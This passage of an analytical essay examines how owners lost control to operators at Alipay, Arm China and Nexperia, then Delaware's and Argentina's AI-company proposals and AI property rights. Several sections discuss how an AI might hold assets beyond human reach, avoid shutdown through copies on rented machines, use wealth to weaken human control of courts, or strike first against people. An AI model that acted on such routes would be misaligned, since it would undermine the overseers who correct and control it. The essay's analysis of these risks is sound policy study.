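Yahoo bought into Alibaba in 2005, paying $1 billion and contributing its own Chinese business. By early 2011 it held about 43 percent and SoftBank about 30 percent, both through shares in a Cayman Islands holding company. China restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses, and foreign investors usually got around this with contracts. Chinese citizens legally owned the licensed company, and signed over its profits and control of its decisions to a company that foreigners could own. This arrangement, known as a variable interest entity, gave foreigners income and control as long as the Chinese citizens kept to the contracts.

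Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, moved Alipay out of Alibaba in three steps. Alibaba transferred 70 percent of Alipay to a Chinese company owned by Ma and a colleague in June 2009, and the rest in August 2010. Ma's company paid about 330 million yuan (about $50 million) in total. Contracts still gave Alibaba the profits and control until Ma ended them in early 2011. Yahoo told its own shareholders about the changes in May, and its share price fell by about 7 percent the next day.

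Yahoo and Alibaba disagreed about what Alibaba's board had known. The board had four directors: Ma, his colleague Joe Tsai, Yahoo's co-founder Jerry Yang and SoftBank's founder Masayoshi Son. Yahoo stated that the board and shareholders had not known about or approved either the August 2010 transfer or the ending of the contracts, and that it had learned of both on 31 March 2011. Alibaba replied that the board had discussed the move to Chinese ownership in July 2009. Both statements could be true, because they concern different steps. An investor who heard in 2009 that the title had moved had little reason to object while the contracts still brought in the profits. Yahoo lost money because the contracts ended, and the 2009 discussion doesn't show that the board agreed to end them.

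They also disagreed about whether Chinese law had required it. In June 2010 China's central bank announced that payment companies would need a licence. Separate rules, not yet issued, would set the conditions for companies with foreign investors. Ma said that the central bank had asked applicants early in 2011 to declare whether foreigners controlled them through contracts, and that Alipay would have risked its licence if he had kept the contracts. Alipay received a licence in May. Critics in China and abroad answered that no published rule banned such contracts. They also noted that Tencent, whose largest shareholder was South African, got a licence for its payment business on the same day. These points weaken Ma's case but don't disprove it, because outsiders didn't know what each applicant had told the central bank.

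Even if Ma was right that the licence required Alipay to have a Chinese owner, that wouldn't explain why the owner was Ma, or why his company paid only $50 million.

The parties settled on 29 July 2011, after what Uhlman (2011), in *Yahoo, Alibaba Reach Deal On Alipay's Future*, described as months of contention. Alipay stayed with Ma's company but would pay Alibaba a fee that included 49.9 percent of its pre-tax profit, according to the joint announcement on Business Wire. If Alipay went public or a similar event occurred, Alibaba would receive 37.5 percent of Alipay's value, with a minimum of $2 billion and a maximum of $6 billion. The minimum was about forty times what Ma's company had paid for Alipay. The maximum applied once Alipay was worth more than $16 billion, so Alipay's owners would have kept all of any value above that. Under Alibaba, SoftBank and Yahoo's *Framework Agreement*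 (2011), Ma and Tsai also pledged Alibaba shares as security.

Yahoo and SoftBank had weak alternatives to a settlement. A Chinese court was unlikely to return Alipay to a foreign-owned company if Alipay might lose its licence as a result. The two investors held half the board seats, so they could not dismiss Ma on their own, and they probably didn't want to, since most of their money was in the rest of Alibaba and he was running it very well. Ma also had reason to settle, because he hoped to list Alibaba on a stock exchange and new investors would want to know how he had treated the existing ones.

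The settlement turned out well for the investors. Alibaba bought back half of Yahoo's stake in 2012 in a deal worth $7.1 billion. Yahoo made another $9.4 billion when Alibaba listed its shares in September 2014, and Fortune's *Yahoo earned a $9.4 billion windfall from selling shares in Alibaba’s IPO* (2014) reports that Yahoo still had 383 million shares, then worth about $34 billion. A new agreement in 2014 removed the $6 billion limit, and in 2019 Alibaba took a 33 percent stake in Ant, which by then owned Alipay. Ma had taken a valuable business from his investors at a very low price, but they still made about fifty times their money by leaving him in charge of the rest. An owner who judges an operator only by its own income could be content with this, but the investors never regained control of Alipay, and their compensation for it depended on what Ma would agree to.

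### Arm China: the seal and the register

The British company Arm designs the processors in nearly all smartphones. In 2018 it sold 51 percent of its Chinese business to a group of investors for $775 million. Yicai Global's *Battle for Control of Arm’s China JV Rages On* puts Arm's later share at 47.3 percent and the Chinese investment firm Hopu's at 36 percent.

In June 2020 Arm China's board voted to remove the chief executive, Allen Wu, after an investigation found that he had not disclosed conflicts of interest. The vote was seven to one, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Semiconductor Heist of the Century*, an analyst's account that is hostile to Wu. It alleges that he offered Arm China's customers discounts if they invested in his own firm, Alphatecture. Wu refused to leave. Yicai Global's *Board Decision to Replace CEO Is Illegal, Arm China Says* reported his side's argument that the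 board meeting was improperly convened, so the vote had no legal force and Wu remained the company's legal representative.

That last claim mattered most because a Chinese company has to register one person with the local authorities as its legal representative. This person can sign contracts for the company and start or drop lawsuits in its name. If the board dismisses its legal representative, that same person may therefore end up directing the company's side of the lawsuit over the dismissal.

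A Chinese company also has an official seal, or chop, registered with the police. Banks, courts and government offices treat a stamped document as the company's own act, often without asking who stamped it. Whoever holds the seal can move money, hire and dismiss staff, and sign contracts with customers. According to TechNode (2022), Wu took control of the seal after the vote and in effect kept running the company.

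A manager who held both the company seal and the post of legal representative was hard to remove. To register a new representative, a company usually had to submit its original business licence and an application stamped with its seal, and Wu had both the licence and the seal. To have a new seal made, the company needed the cooperation of its registered representative, who was Wu. An owner with 83 percent of the shares and a valid board vote could therefore be blocked indefinitely unless an official agreed to intervene. The company law in force since July 2024 has partly eased this problem by having the incoming representative sign the application.

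Wu also kept his own security staff at the offices, and in July 2020 an open letter in the name of Arm China's employees asked the Chinese government to protect the company. It is hard to know how many employees agreed with it, since the letter defended Wu and he still decided who worked there.

Arm had one strong source of leverage. Arm China earned most of its money by licensing Arm's designs, and Arm could in principle have stopped supplying them. But the Chinese business provided roughly a fifth of Arm's revenue in those years, so Arm would have seriously hurt itself and might have driven its Chinese customers to other designs. This is close to the hold-up problem that the phone company and its contractor faced, except that here each side could do the other great harm and neither could end the relationship without serious losses.

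The circle broke in April 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced* reports that Arm went to court for new registration documents and a new seal. On 28 April government records showed that Wu had lost all his positions, and the next day Arm, its owner SoftBank, and Hopu announced a unanimous board vote for two new chief executives. Arm (2022) stressed that the Shenzhen authorities had registered one of them, Liu Renchen, as legal representative. Liu advised the government and helped lead a research institute in Shenzhen. According to International Business Times' *Arm China Opposes Board's Move To Oust CEO*, Wu's side protested that the process of changing the documents was flawed. The protest made little difference, because once the register showed Liu's name, the company could order a new seal and the one Wu held was no longer useful.

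Nobody has fully explained why Shenzhen acted when it did. SoftBank wanted to list Arm's shares and badly needed the dispute settled, and having a local man head the company may have made the change easier for officials to accept. The owners regained only some of their control. When Arm listed in New York in 2023, it warned investors that neither it nor SoftBank controlled Arm China's operations, although Arm China was then Arm's largest customer.

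### Nexperia: how states took control from the owner

Nexperia makes simple chips in enormous numbers, many of them for cars. Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

The United States acted first, adding Wingtech to its Entity List in December 2024. Exporting many goods to a listed company requires a licence, which officials normally refuse. On 30 September 2025 the United States published a rule extending the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The rule covered Nexperia because Wingtech owned it, regardless of what Wingtech did.

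On the same day, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, for the first time since 1952 according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). For a year, Nexperia would need permission to move parts of the company or dismiss executives. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), the minister wrote that Zhang was moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company that Zhang controlled and largely owned, and that there were plans to close or greatly shrink the European sites. The minister denied having taken over Nexperia and described the state as a supervisor that could stop harmful decisions.

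A court did take control away from Wingtech, at the request of some of Nexperia's own directors. On 1 October they asked the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to investigate how Zhang was running Nexperia. Within a week the court had suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and transferred all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia to an administrator. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court provisionally found that Nexperia had ordered about $200 million worth of wafers, the silicon discs from which factories make chips, for 2025 from another company of Zhang's, when it needed $80 million worth at most. If so, this was tunnelling much like the Russian kind, at the expense of Wingtech's other shareholders as well as Nexperia. Wingtech disputes the findings.

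The court formally acted independently, as the Dutch government maintains, but its intervention and the government's were connected. The state joined the court case to explain its order. *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, also notes that the court's decision mentions talks in June 2025 between American and Dutch officials. The Americans had indicated that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to qualify for an exemption from the new rule.

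Wingtech still owns Nexperia. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and left its measures in force, which kept Nexperia's European managers in charge, as Sterling and Meijer reported for Reuters. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* states that the shares "are and remain the property" of Yuching Holding, a Wingtech subsidiary. Yuching has lost its majority of votes while the proceedings last. The court left it one share so it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information.

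The minister suspended his order in November 2025, after China resumed allowing exports of Nexperia's chips, and the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year. The court's measures didn't depend on either and stayed in place. Wingtech made a net loss of 623 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, after a profit of 1.5 billion a year earlier, and its shares fell more than 70 percent.

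### Nexperia: the Chinese unit goes its own way

China's government responded on 4 October 2025 by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain and ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where factories cut them into chips, then package and test the chips. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that about 70 percent of its shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China. The restrictions soon left carmakers short of chips, and some had to stop production.

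A state had imposed the restrictions, but Nexperia's local managers took the next steps. The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ* reported that in mid-October they told employees in China to keep following local instructions and to ignore outside instructions that the Chinese company's legal representative had not authorised. They promised to pay wages and bonuses themselves, according to Yang. When headquarters dismissed John Chang, the head of sales, the Chinese unit refused to let him go, citing Chinese labour law, according to 3DTested's *Nexperia China snubs Dutch HQ amid spat that threatens automotive production*.

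Nexperia's headquarters accuses the managers of its Chinese companies of misappropriating the companies' seals, opening unauthorised bank accounts and telling customers to pay into them, sending false letters to customers and suppliers, and refusing to pay for wafers. At the end of October it stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. The Chinese unit replied that headquarters owed it about a billion yuan. Each side was now withholding something the other needed to make finished chips.

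Both sides began replacing what they had lost. Headquarters added capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hired outside manufacturers. The Chinese unit looked for Chinese wafers. The China Daily article *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026) reported the unit's claim that it had reached mass production on large 12-inch wafers in less than eleven months. That claim may be too optimistic, since China Daily is state-owned and the source was the unit's own top executive, speaking at a product launch. But the unit has clearly survived without headquarters for a year.

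Nexperia's headquarters removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts with effect from 1 October 2025 and booked one-off losses of $1.18 billion, more than half of that year's revenue, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Revenue for 2025 fell only slightly, to $2.04 billion, but that figure excludes the units for only the last three months of the year. Nexperia also says it received no substantive response when it requested financial data from China, which a parent company would normally get from its subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

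The Chinese managers were disobeying Nexperia's headquarters, which owned their units, but headquarters was itself run by people whom its owner, Wingtech, had not chosen. The officials whom the Dutch court appointed to run Nexperia say that Wingtech now controls the Chinese units. So Wingtech owns the whole group but controls perhaps only those units. Headquarters still owns them but controls only the rest of the group.

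Each side has gone to court in the country where it is stronger. In May 2026 Wingtech disclosed that it had sued Nexperia in Dongguan under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies claim damages from anyone who helps to carry out discriminatory foreign measures. Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan and an end to the Dutch order and court measures. Failing that, it wants the court to give it the shares in Nexperia and its subsidiaries without payment. In August the Dongguan court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets, together with Nexperia's shares in the five Chinese companies.

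Nexperia responded in November by suing Wingtech in the Netherlands for damages that it puts at $2 billion. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that a Dutch court also granted an injunction protecting Nexperia's intellectual property in the European Union. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech, Zhang and others not to interfere with Nexperia's business, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). It also told Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. Most breaches carry a fine of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total. That maximum is about 7 percent of what Wingtech paid for Nexperia. Wingtech might well accept such a fine to get the company back, but a court could collect from the shares it still has in the Netherlands. Wingtech plans to appeal and says that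 the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

Wingtech may yet lose part of its ownership of Nexperia in the dispute. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech told the Shanghai stock exchange that the court-appointed officials preferred a plan called "Two Circles", under which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take a controlling stake in the rest. Wingtech called this expropriation. The officials deny that they are trying to expropriate anyone or divide the company, and say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake. But the court has allowed them to ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. As of early December 2026, neither side had regained what it had lost.

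### What kept the operators in place

All three groups of operators physically held something that the owners could not quickly replace, such as the Dongguan plant or Wu's company seal. Any workshop could have copied the seal in an afternoon, but it was valuable only because banks and officials accepted its stamp and would have refused a copy. A seal therefore gives its holder no power once the authorities stop accepting it, while a factory gives its operator some power even when every court is hostile.

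Employees decide whom to obey partly by guessing who will win. Suppose that an employee will keep a job worth 100 if he sides with the winner and lose it if he sides with the loser, and that siding with headquarters also costs him 20 in wages that the local manager withholds. He does better by siding with headquarters only if he thinks it has more than a 60 percent chance of winning. Without the withheld wages, the threshold would be 50 percent. Headquarters is unlikely to win if the other employees ignore it, so his estimate depends largely on what he expects them to do. A letter telling everyone to follow local instructions is therefore more powerful than it looks, because it changes what each employee expects of the rest, even if none of them particularly likes the local manager. A local manager who pays the wages and is in the factory every day has a large advantage over a headquarters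 in Nijmegen.

Possession, staff and registration mostly gave the operators time. An authority usually decided the outcome. At Alipay it was China's central bank, at Arm China it was the Shenzhen registration office, and at Nexperia it was two courts, each with force in only one country. The operator did not need the authority's support. For almost two years, Wu could stay as long as no official acted on the board's vote. When one did, he lost his position within days, although he still had the seal.

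A state can take control of a company from its owner without holding the company's seal or having the loyalty of its staff. The Dutch court moved Wingtech's votes to an administrator with a single decision. But a state's power largely ends at its border, so Nexperia's Chinese factories could ignore a ruling that the European ones obeyed. Owners also have different remedies against a state than against a manager. Yahoo and SoftBank could bargain with Ma because he wanted something from investors in future, while Wingtech's most effective help against the Dutch measures has come from another state. Few owners have a government willing to restrict chip exports on their behalf, and Norway, though itself a state, hasn't been able to free its shares in Russia.

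These disputes are famous partly because they are rare. Hundreds of thousands of companies with foreign owners operate in China, and nearly all of them replace their managers without anyone taking the company seal. The three cases are therefore poor evidence of how often operators rebel, but better evidence of what an owner can do about it. That depended surprisingly little on the size of the owner's stake. The owners with 83 and 100 percent did no better than Yahoo, and arguably worse.

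Careful owners make somebody from headquarters the legal representative, lock the seal in a safe that takes two people to open, and divide production so that no single plant handles 70 percent of shipments. This is easy for one company. The AI imagined earlier, with ten thousand separate firms, would need ten thousand trustworthy representatives, and in China each of them would have to be human. They would all be operators too, with the same opportunity that Wu had. An AI could keep the passwords to its machines and bank accounts itself, which would replace some of what a seal does, but it could not stop a registrar from recording someone else as the person entitled to sell the factory. In such a dispute, the human manager would probably find a friendly authority much more easily than the AI.

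## Companies run by AI: the Delaware and Argentine proposals

Yahoo and Wingtech could at least go to court as owners, but an AI could not, because no major legal system treats an AI as a person. The law treats it as software that somebody owns, and whatever it earns normally belongs to a person or company too. Delaware and Argentina have both proposed companies that an AI would run, and both proposals have attracted attention as a first step towards AI systems that own things.

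### What an AI can hold today

A person or company can own assets and let an AI decide what to do with them. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, an AI agent called Luna runs the shop, choosing the stock, setting prices and hiring staff, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). A person could also promise to hold assets for an AI's own purposes, but the AI couldn't sue if that person stopped following its instructions or spent the money.

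A trust would help a little. Many American states allow trusts that serve a purpose instead of a beneficiary, such as the care of a pet, and an admirer might set one up to pay for an AI's computing. A trustee would hold title, and another person would have to make sure the trustee kept to the purpose. Under the model law that many states follow, a court can remove money it thinks the purpose doesn't need, so such a trust is a poor place for holdings that keep growing.

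In articles published in 2014 and 2015, the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way for a company to operate without a human owner. A founder forms a limited liability company, an American type of business whose internal rules come mostly from its operating agreement. The agreement commits the company to do whatever an AI system decides. The founder transfers assets to the company and then resigns as its only member, or owner. The company then has no owner, but it still owns the assets, and the AI in effect controls the company.

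This works only if the company can survive without members. The model statute that Bayern relied on dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members, but he read that rule as a default that the operating agreement could override. As a fallback, he suggested two companies that own each other. The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes in 2019. Daniel Gervais and John Nay took up the idea in *Science* in 2023. According to *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), Gervais and Nay argued that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI from operating a company with no human in charge.

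Even if Bayern is right, a legislature could close the legal gap with a short amendment. The company would also need a bank account, and American banks generally have to identify a human who controls a company before opening its account. A company with no members would have no owner to object if the state dissolved it.

Cryptocurrency comes closest to property that an AI could hold without anyone's permission. Whoever knows a bitcoin address's private key, which is a long secret number, can spend the coins there, and the network doesn't check whether the spender is human. But the AI has to run on a computer, and whoever controls that computer can switch it off and perhaps copy the key. An AI with copies on several rented machines would be harder to shut down, though each machine would still have an owner. In 2024 admirers of a chatbot called Truth Terminal sent valuable tokens to a wallet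 associated with it, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet.

Some digital money is also easier to seize than bitcoin. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest dollar-linked tokens, can freeze the tokens at any address. In 2016, after a hacker took about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund, most users of the Ethereum network switched to altered software that moved the money back. Unlike the company seal that Allen Wu held at Arm China, a private key works without an official having to accept it. But it works only for what is on the blockchain, so its holder can't use it to get the sale of a factory recorded in a land registry.

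### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated 2 June 2026, would create a new type of business, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. An AIC could own property, make contracts and pursue any lawful purpose except banking, as long as it kept to a written statement of its business. An AIC whose stated business was investing could presumably hold shares in thousands of companies, as Norway's fund does.

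The AI would own none of the company's assets. An AIC must have exactly one member, either an individual or an ordinary Delaware company, partnership or trust. During the trial period only organisations could apply, so every member would be an organisation. The member is entitled to the profits. It can alter or retrain the AI agent, read all the company's records, dissolve the company at any time and keep what remains after the debts are paid. The company therefore has title to the assets, the member has the income and the residual control rights, and the AI has day-to-day control for as long as the member allows. Rhee (2024) argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* that the law could go further and make an AI a legal person, able to be a member itself.

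The member has duties as well. It must put in enough cash at the start and add more whenever the company's capital falls short, and creditors can enforce this. If the AI agent stops working, the member must run the company until it appoints a new agent, which it must do within 30 days. In return, the member is not liable for the company's debts unless the company was short of capital or the member used it for fraud or a willful violation of law. The member is also liable if it let the company do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.

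The draft blocks Bayern's method for this type of company. If the member dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt and no one replaces it, the AIC must dissolve, and the operating agreement cannot change that. An AIC also can't be the member of another AIC. It could perhaps avoid this rule by owning an ordinary Delaware company that became the second AIC's member. The draft doesn't expressly forbid that, but state officials would have to approve the second AIC.

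Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", but the draft lets only the member start a lawsuit in the company's name. If a supplier cheated the company, the AI would have to persuade the member to sue. The AI would be even worse off if the member took the company's money, because the member owes the company a duty of loyalty but is also the only one who can sue on its behalf for a breach of that duty.

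The state would have even stronger powers. AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can waive some rules. A committee that includes the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice would decide who could take part, and each applicant would have to swear that it could shut down its AI agent. The secretary of state could order an AIC to dissolve immediately on reasonable grounds to believe that the member was breaking the law or doing something harmful to the state or its residents. The member could appeal to the committee, which the secretary chairs, but the draft rules out the usual court review of such decisions. Each trial would have to finish within 24 months, and the law would expire after 36 months unless the legislature renewed it. An AI therefore could not rely on an AIC to build up holdings over decades.

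### Who gains from the Delaware plan

Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that the public case for the plan came from the official who would run it, Delaware's secretary of state Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and the founder of the firm building it, John Nay of Norm Ai. Norm Ai leads the state's partnership with industry on the new framework. Delaware also has money at stake. Spotlight Delaware reports that taxes and fees on companies with their legal home in the state bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so two million of them would bring in another $2 billion.

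Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law provides for them, and that a registered company at least gives their victims someone to sue. This is a reasonable argument, but victims can recover only as much as the company can pay. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), the legal scholar Claudio Zucca points out that AI companies cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them, each with very little capital. Suppose an AI agent causes $10 million of damage. A single company with $10 million could pay for all of it, but if the owner had split the business into 100 companies with $100,000 each, the one responsible could pay only 1 percent. Delaware's draft would slow such splitting by requiring a separate application for each product or service and letting the secretary of state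 set a minimum amount of capital.

Zucca's other concern is that if thousands of AI companies run on the same model, a single defect can cause harm at all of them at once. This is harder to fix with capital rules for each company. An AI that owns many companies to spread its risks also gets much less protection if the same AI manages all of them.

Other critics question the plan's protection for owners. Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would want to shield the owners of a dangerous AI from liability, and notes that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether the shield would work. James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee in Congress, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill as of 19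 November. The legislature is not expected to take it up before 2027, and the bill would need the support of three-fifths of the members of each house.

### Argentina's automated companies

President Javier Milei's plan for Argentina is bolder. In a *Financial Times* article on 4 June 2026, he proposed a "non-human corporation", run by AI agents or robots, that could have human shareholders but would not need them, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. It sounds as if an AI could have such a company to itself.

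His government's own draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), published in May, is more cautious. Article 14 defines an "automated company" as one that carries on its business through AI agents or other autonomous systems and needs no staff for its ordinary operation. The company must include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and it is liable with its own assets for the harm its systems cause. But it still needs owners, because Article 1 defines a company as something one or more persons form by agreeing to contribute to it. Those persons may be companies, and a company with one member may own another such company, so the human owners could be several steps away. Shareholders would also still elect a corporation's directors.

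The draft would also make it risky for a person to pose as the owner on an AI's behalf. Article 20 bans hidden partners and people who lend them their names, and Article 21 makes both liable without limit for the company's debts if it can't pay. These articles were surely written with human partners in mind, and a court might decide that an AI cannot be a partner of any kind. Even so, the risk of losing everything they own would deter most people.

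Courts could reach the assets in other ways. A judge may disregard the separate existence of a company that somebody uses to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof that anyone meant to defraud. If a company's main, continuing business is criminal, a court must liquidate it. Whatever is left after its debts are paid goes to the state to fund schools, except where members prove they acted in good faith.

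However, Article 14 does not require a trial period, a committee or special capital. An AI with a cooperative human owner would therefore probably have more freedom in Argentina than in Delaware. Muñoz's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (2026) reports that opponents raised this lack of state control at a Senate hearing in June, along with liability, money laundering and jobs. The government revived the bill in committee in August but decided later that month to amend it. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the main change would concern automated companies. El Cronista notes that the law in force does not provide for a company without persons.

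Some American states have instead moved to limit the legal status of AI. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising an AI as a legal person. Neither Delaware's plan nor Argentina's draft would obviously conflict with these laws, because the legal person in each is the company. An Ohio bill, as introduced in 2025, would go much further by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors or managers. If it became law, Ohio might refuse to recognise the manager of an AIC that was lawful in Delaware.

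### Who records an AI's shares

Suppose an AIC buys shares in a large American company. A broker takes the order and records the AIC as the buyer. The company's register of shareholders probably doesn't name the AIC, because for most American shares it names a firm that holds them on behalf of brokers. Dividends pass from the company through that firm and the broker to the AIC's bank account. At every step, an institution run by people has to treat the AIC as the owner, and a court or regulator can order that institution to stop.

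In ordinary times this wouldn't hinder the AI much. Brokers and registrars handle millions of such records by computer and rarely ask who controls a company, as long as its papers are in order. The member would want the dividends to continue, so it would have a reason to leave a successful AI alone. An AI could quite possibly manage large holdings for years without interference.

Passive ownership runs into difficulty when somebody in authority objects, because the owner, unlike the managers of Nexperia's Chinese factories, possesses nothing except its claim. An AI that took passive stakes to avoid the work of running companies would also give up possession, the one kind of power over an asset that doesn't depend on official recognition. Its position would be weaker than Norway's with its Russian shares, since the AI would need a person or company even to hire a lawyer.

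Passive holdings would therefore be of limited use to an AI in a conflict with people. The AI could spend the income while relations were good, but a government that considered it dangerous could freeze most of the holdings within days, at least in countries where that government's orders are enforced. Bitcoin would be harder to freeze, but the AI could spend it only with sellers who accept it.

### Would owning property keep an AI peaceful?

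Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems should have rights to hold property, make contracts and sue for damages. Their main concern is human safety. If a capable AI has goals that people don't share, each side may strike first for fear that the other will try to disable it.

An invented example shows how rights might change this. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Now suppose the two sides can also trade, which raises the value of peace from 3 to 7 for each. Attacking a peaceful partner brings only 5, so an AI that expects peace has a reason to keep it. But trade is worth little to an AI if people can take its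 earnings whenever they like, so Salib and Goldstein think it needs rights that courts will enforce. They think a right not to be harmed would do much less, because it gives the AI nothing to gain from working with people.

Trade doesn't remove the danger completely. In this example, an AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. The gains from trade may also shrink. If AI systems eventually did nearly everything better and more cheaply than people, they might have little reason to buy anything from people, and the AI systems' chances of winning a fight would have improved.

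The historian Yuval Noah Harari worries about what AIs that own property would do with their wealth in peacetime. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he pointed out that companies and even some rivers are already legal persons, but that people have always made their decisions for them. An AI could make its own decisions, so it could run a company with no human executives or shareholders. He had warned in his book *Nexus* (2024) that such an AI might grow rich and spend its money on politics. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre also oppose rights for AI in *The Rights Monster* (2026).

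The question is harder because an AI, unlike a person, could make a million copies of itself overnight. A law that gave rights to each AI system would have to specify whether those copies were one owner or a million. This would affect how much tax they paid, how much each could give to a politician and, as Zucca's argument suggests, how much their victims could recover.

Harari's concern bears directly on Salib and Goldstein's argument that property could keep the peace. Their argument requires an AI to believe that people will respect its property if it behaves well and that it will lose the property if it attacks. People can carry out that threat only while they control the courts and registries, and a rich AI could use its money to weaken that control. It might not need to bribe anyone. If AICs came to pay a third of Delaware's budget, the state's legislators would be reluctant to abolish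 them.

Delaware's draft has the opposite problem. The member could dissolve the company and keep its assets at any time without explanation. People could therefore easily take the holdings away, but an AI would have little reason to believe that good behaviour would protect them. A trial on these terms could show whether AI agents run companies well, but it would reveal much less about whether owning property makes them peaceful, because none of the agents would own any.

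## A firm staffed by copies of one AI: would delegation still lose control?

Jack Ma, Allen Wu and the insiders at Russian oil companies wanted things that the companies' owners did not. An AI might avoid such operators by putting copies of itself in charge. If every operator wanted exactly what the owner wanted, the owner would not have to watch the operators, reward them or guard against theft, and most agency costs would disappear. The AI could then perhaps delegate on a larger scale than any human owner has.

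### The argument from copies

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, took up Coase's question of why companies stop growing. Large companies can spread fixed costs over more sales, and two monopolies that merge can supply each other at cost, without a markup that would have prevented some worthwhile sales. But coordination costs rise faster than the number of people involved, and Dai attributed most of those costs to differences in values. Employees hide what they know, managers audit them, and everyone works at looking loyal. Copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly any work a person can, would have no reason to do this. One copy could ask another for information and expect an honest answer.

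Considering only output, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* adds that some governments might notice this, nationalise all their productive resources and put one AGI in charge.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines such a firm in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot follow the work of 200,000 employees, so he relies on filtered reports. In Patel's scenario, copies of an AI version of Pichai replace Google's 30,000 middle managers. They set each product's strategy, review every change to the code and handle all negotiations. A central AI, "mega-Sundar", sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn, perhaps through written summaries or by altering its own weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Patel thinks Google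 could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for the central AI alone, since one overlooked risk could cost tens of billions.

Patel gives this picture only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right. He expects firms to become much larger but doubts that one firm must absorb the whole economy, because internal plans can become unrealistic unless profits and losses correct them. He also expects one agency problem to get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the firm while its shareholders would know as little as they do now. An AI that owned a firm of its own copies would escape this problem, but an AI with a passive stake in a firm run by another AI would face it like any other shareholder.

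Commenting on Dai's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that disloyalty had not been the main problem in the large companies he knew. The company's plan was too big and complicated for him to understand easily, and explaining it to perfectly loyal workers would still have taken a lot of work. Dai replied that the firm could run each division like a separate company, with a chief executive who stepped in only in the rare cases where coordination would add value.

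This is selective intervention, and copies with the same goals could practise it without the promises that Williamson thought nobody would believe. The copy running the trucking company in his example would have no reason to skip maintenance, and the copy at head office would have no reason to manipulate the accounts. But the owner would still have to know when to step in, and Berkshire's head office did not know when to step in over PacifiCorp's power lines.

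### What copying removes and what it leaves

An owner can lose value because an operator has different goals or information, makes mistakes, or diverges from the owner through separate experience or instructions. Copying helps most with differences in goals because, with one important exception, a new copy has the same goals as the original.

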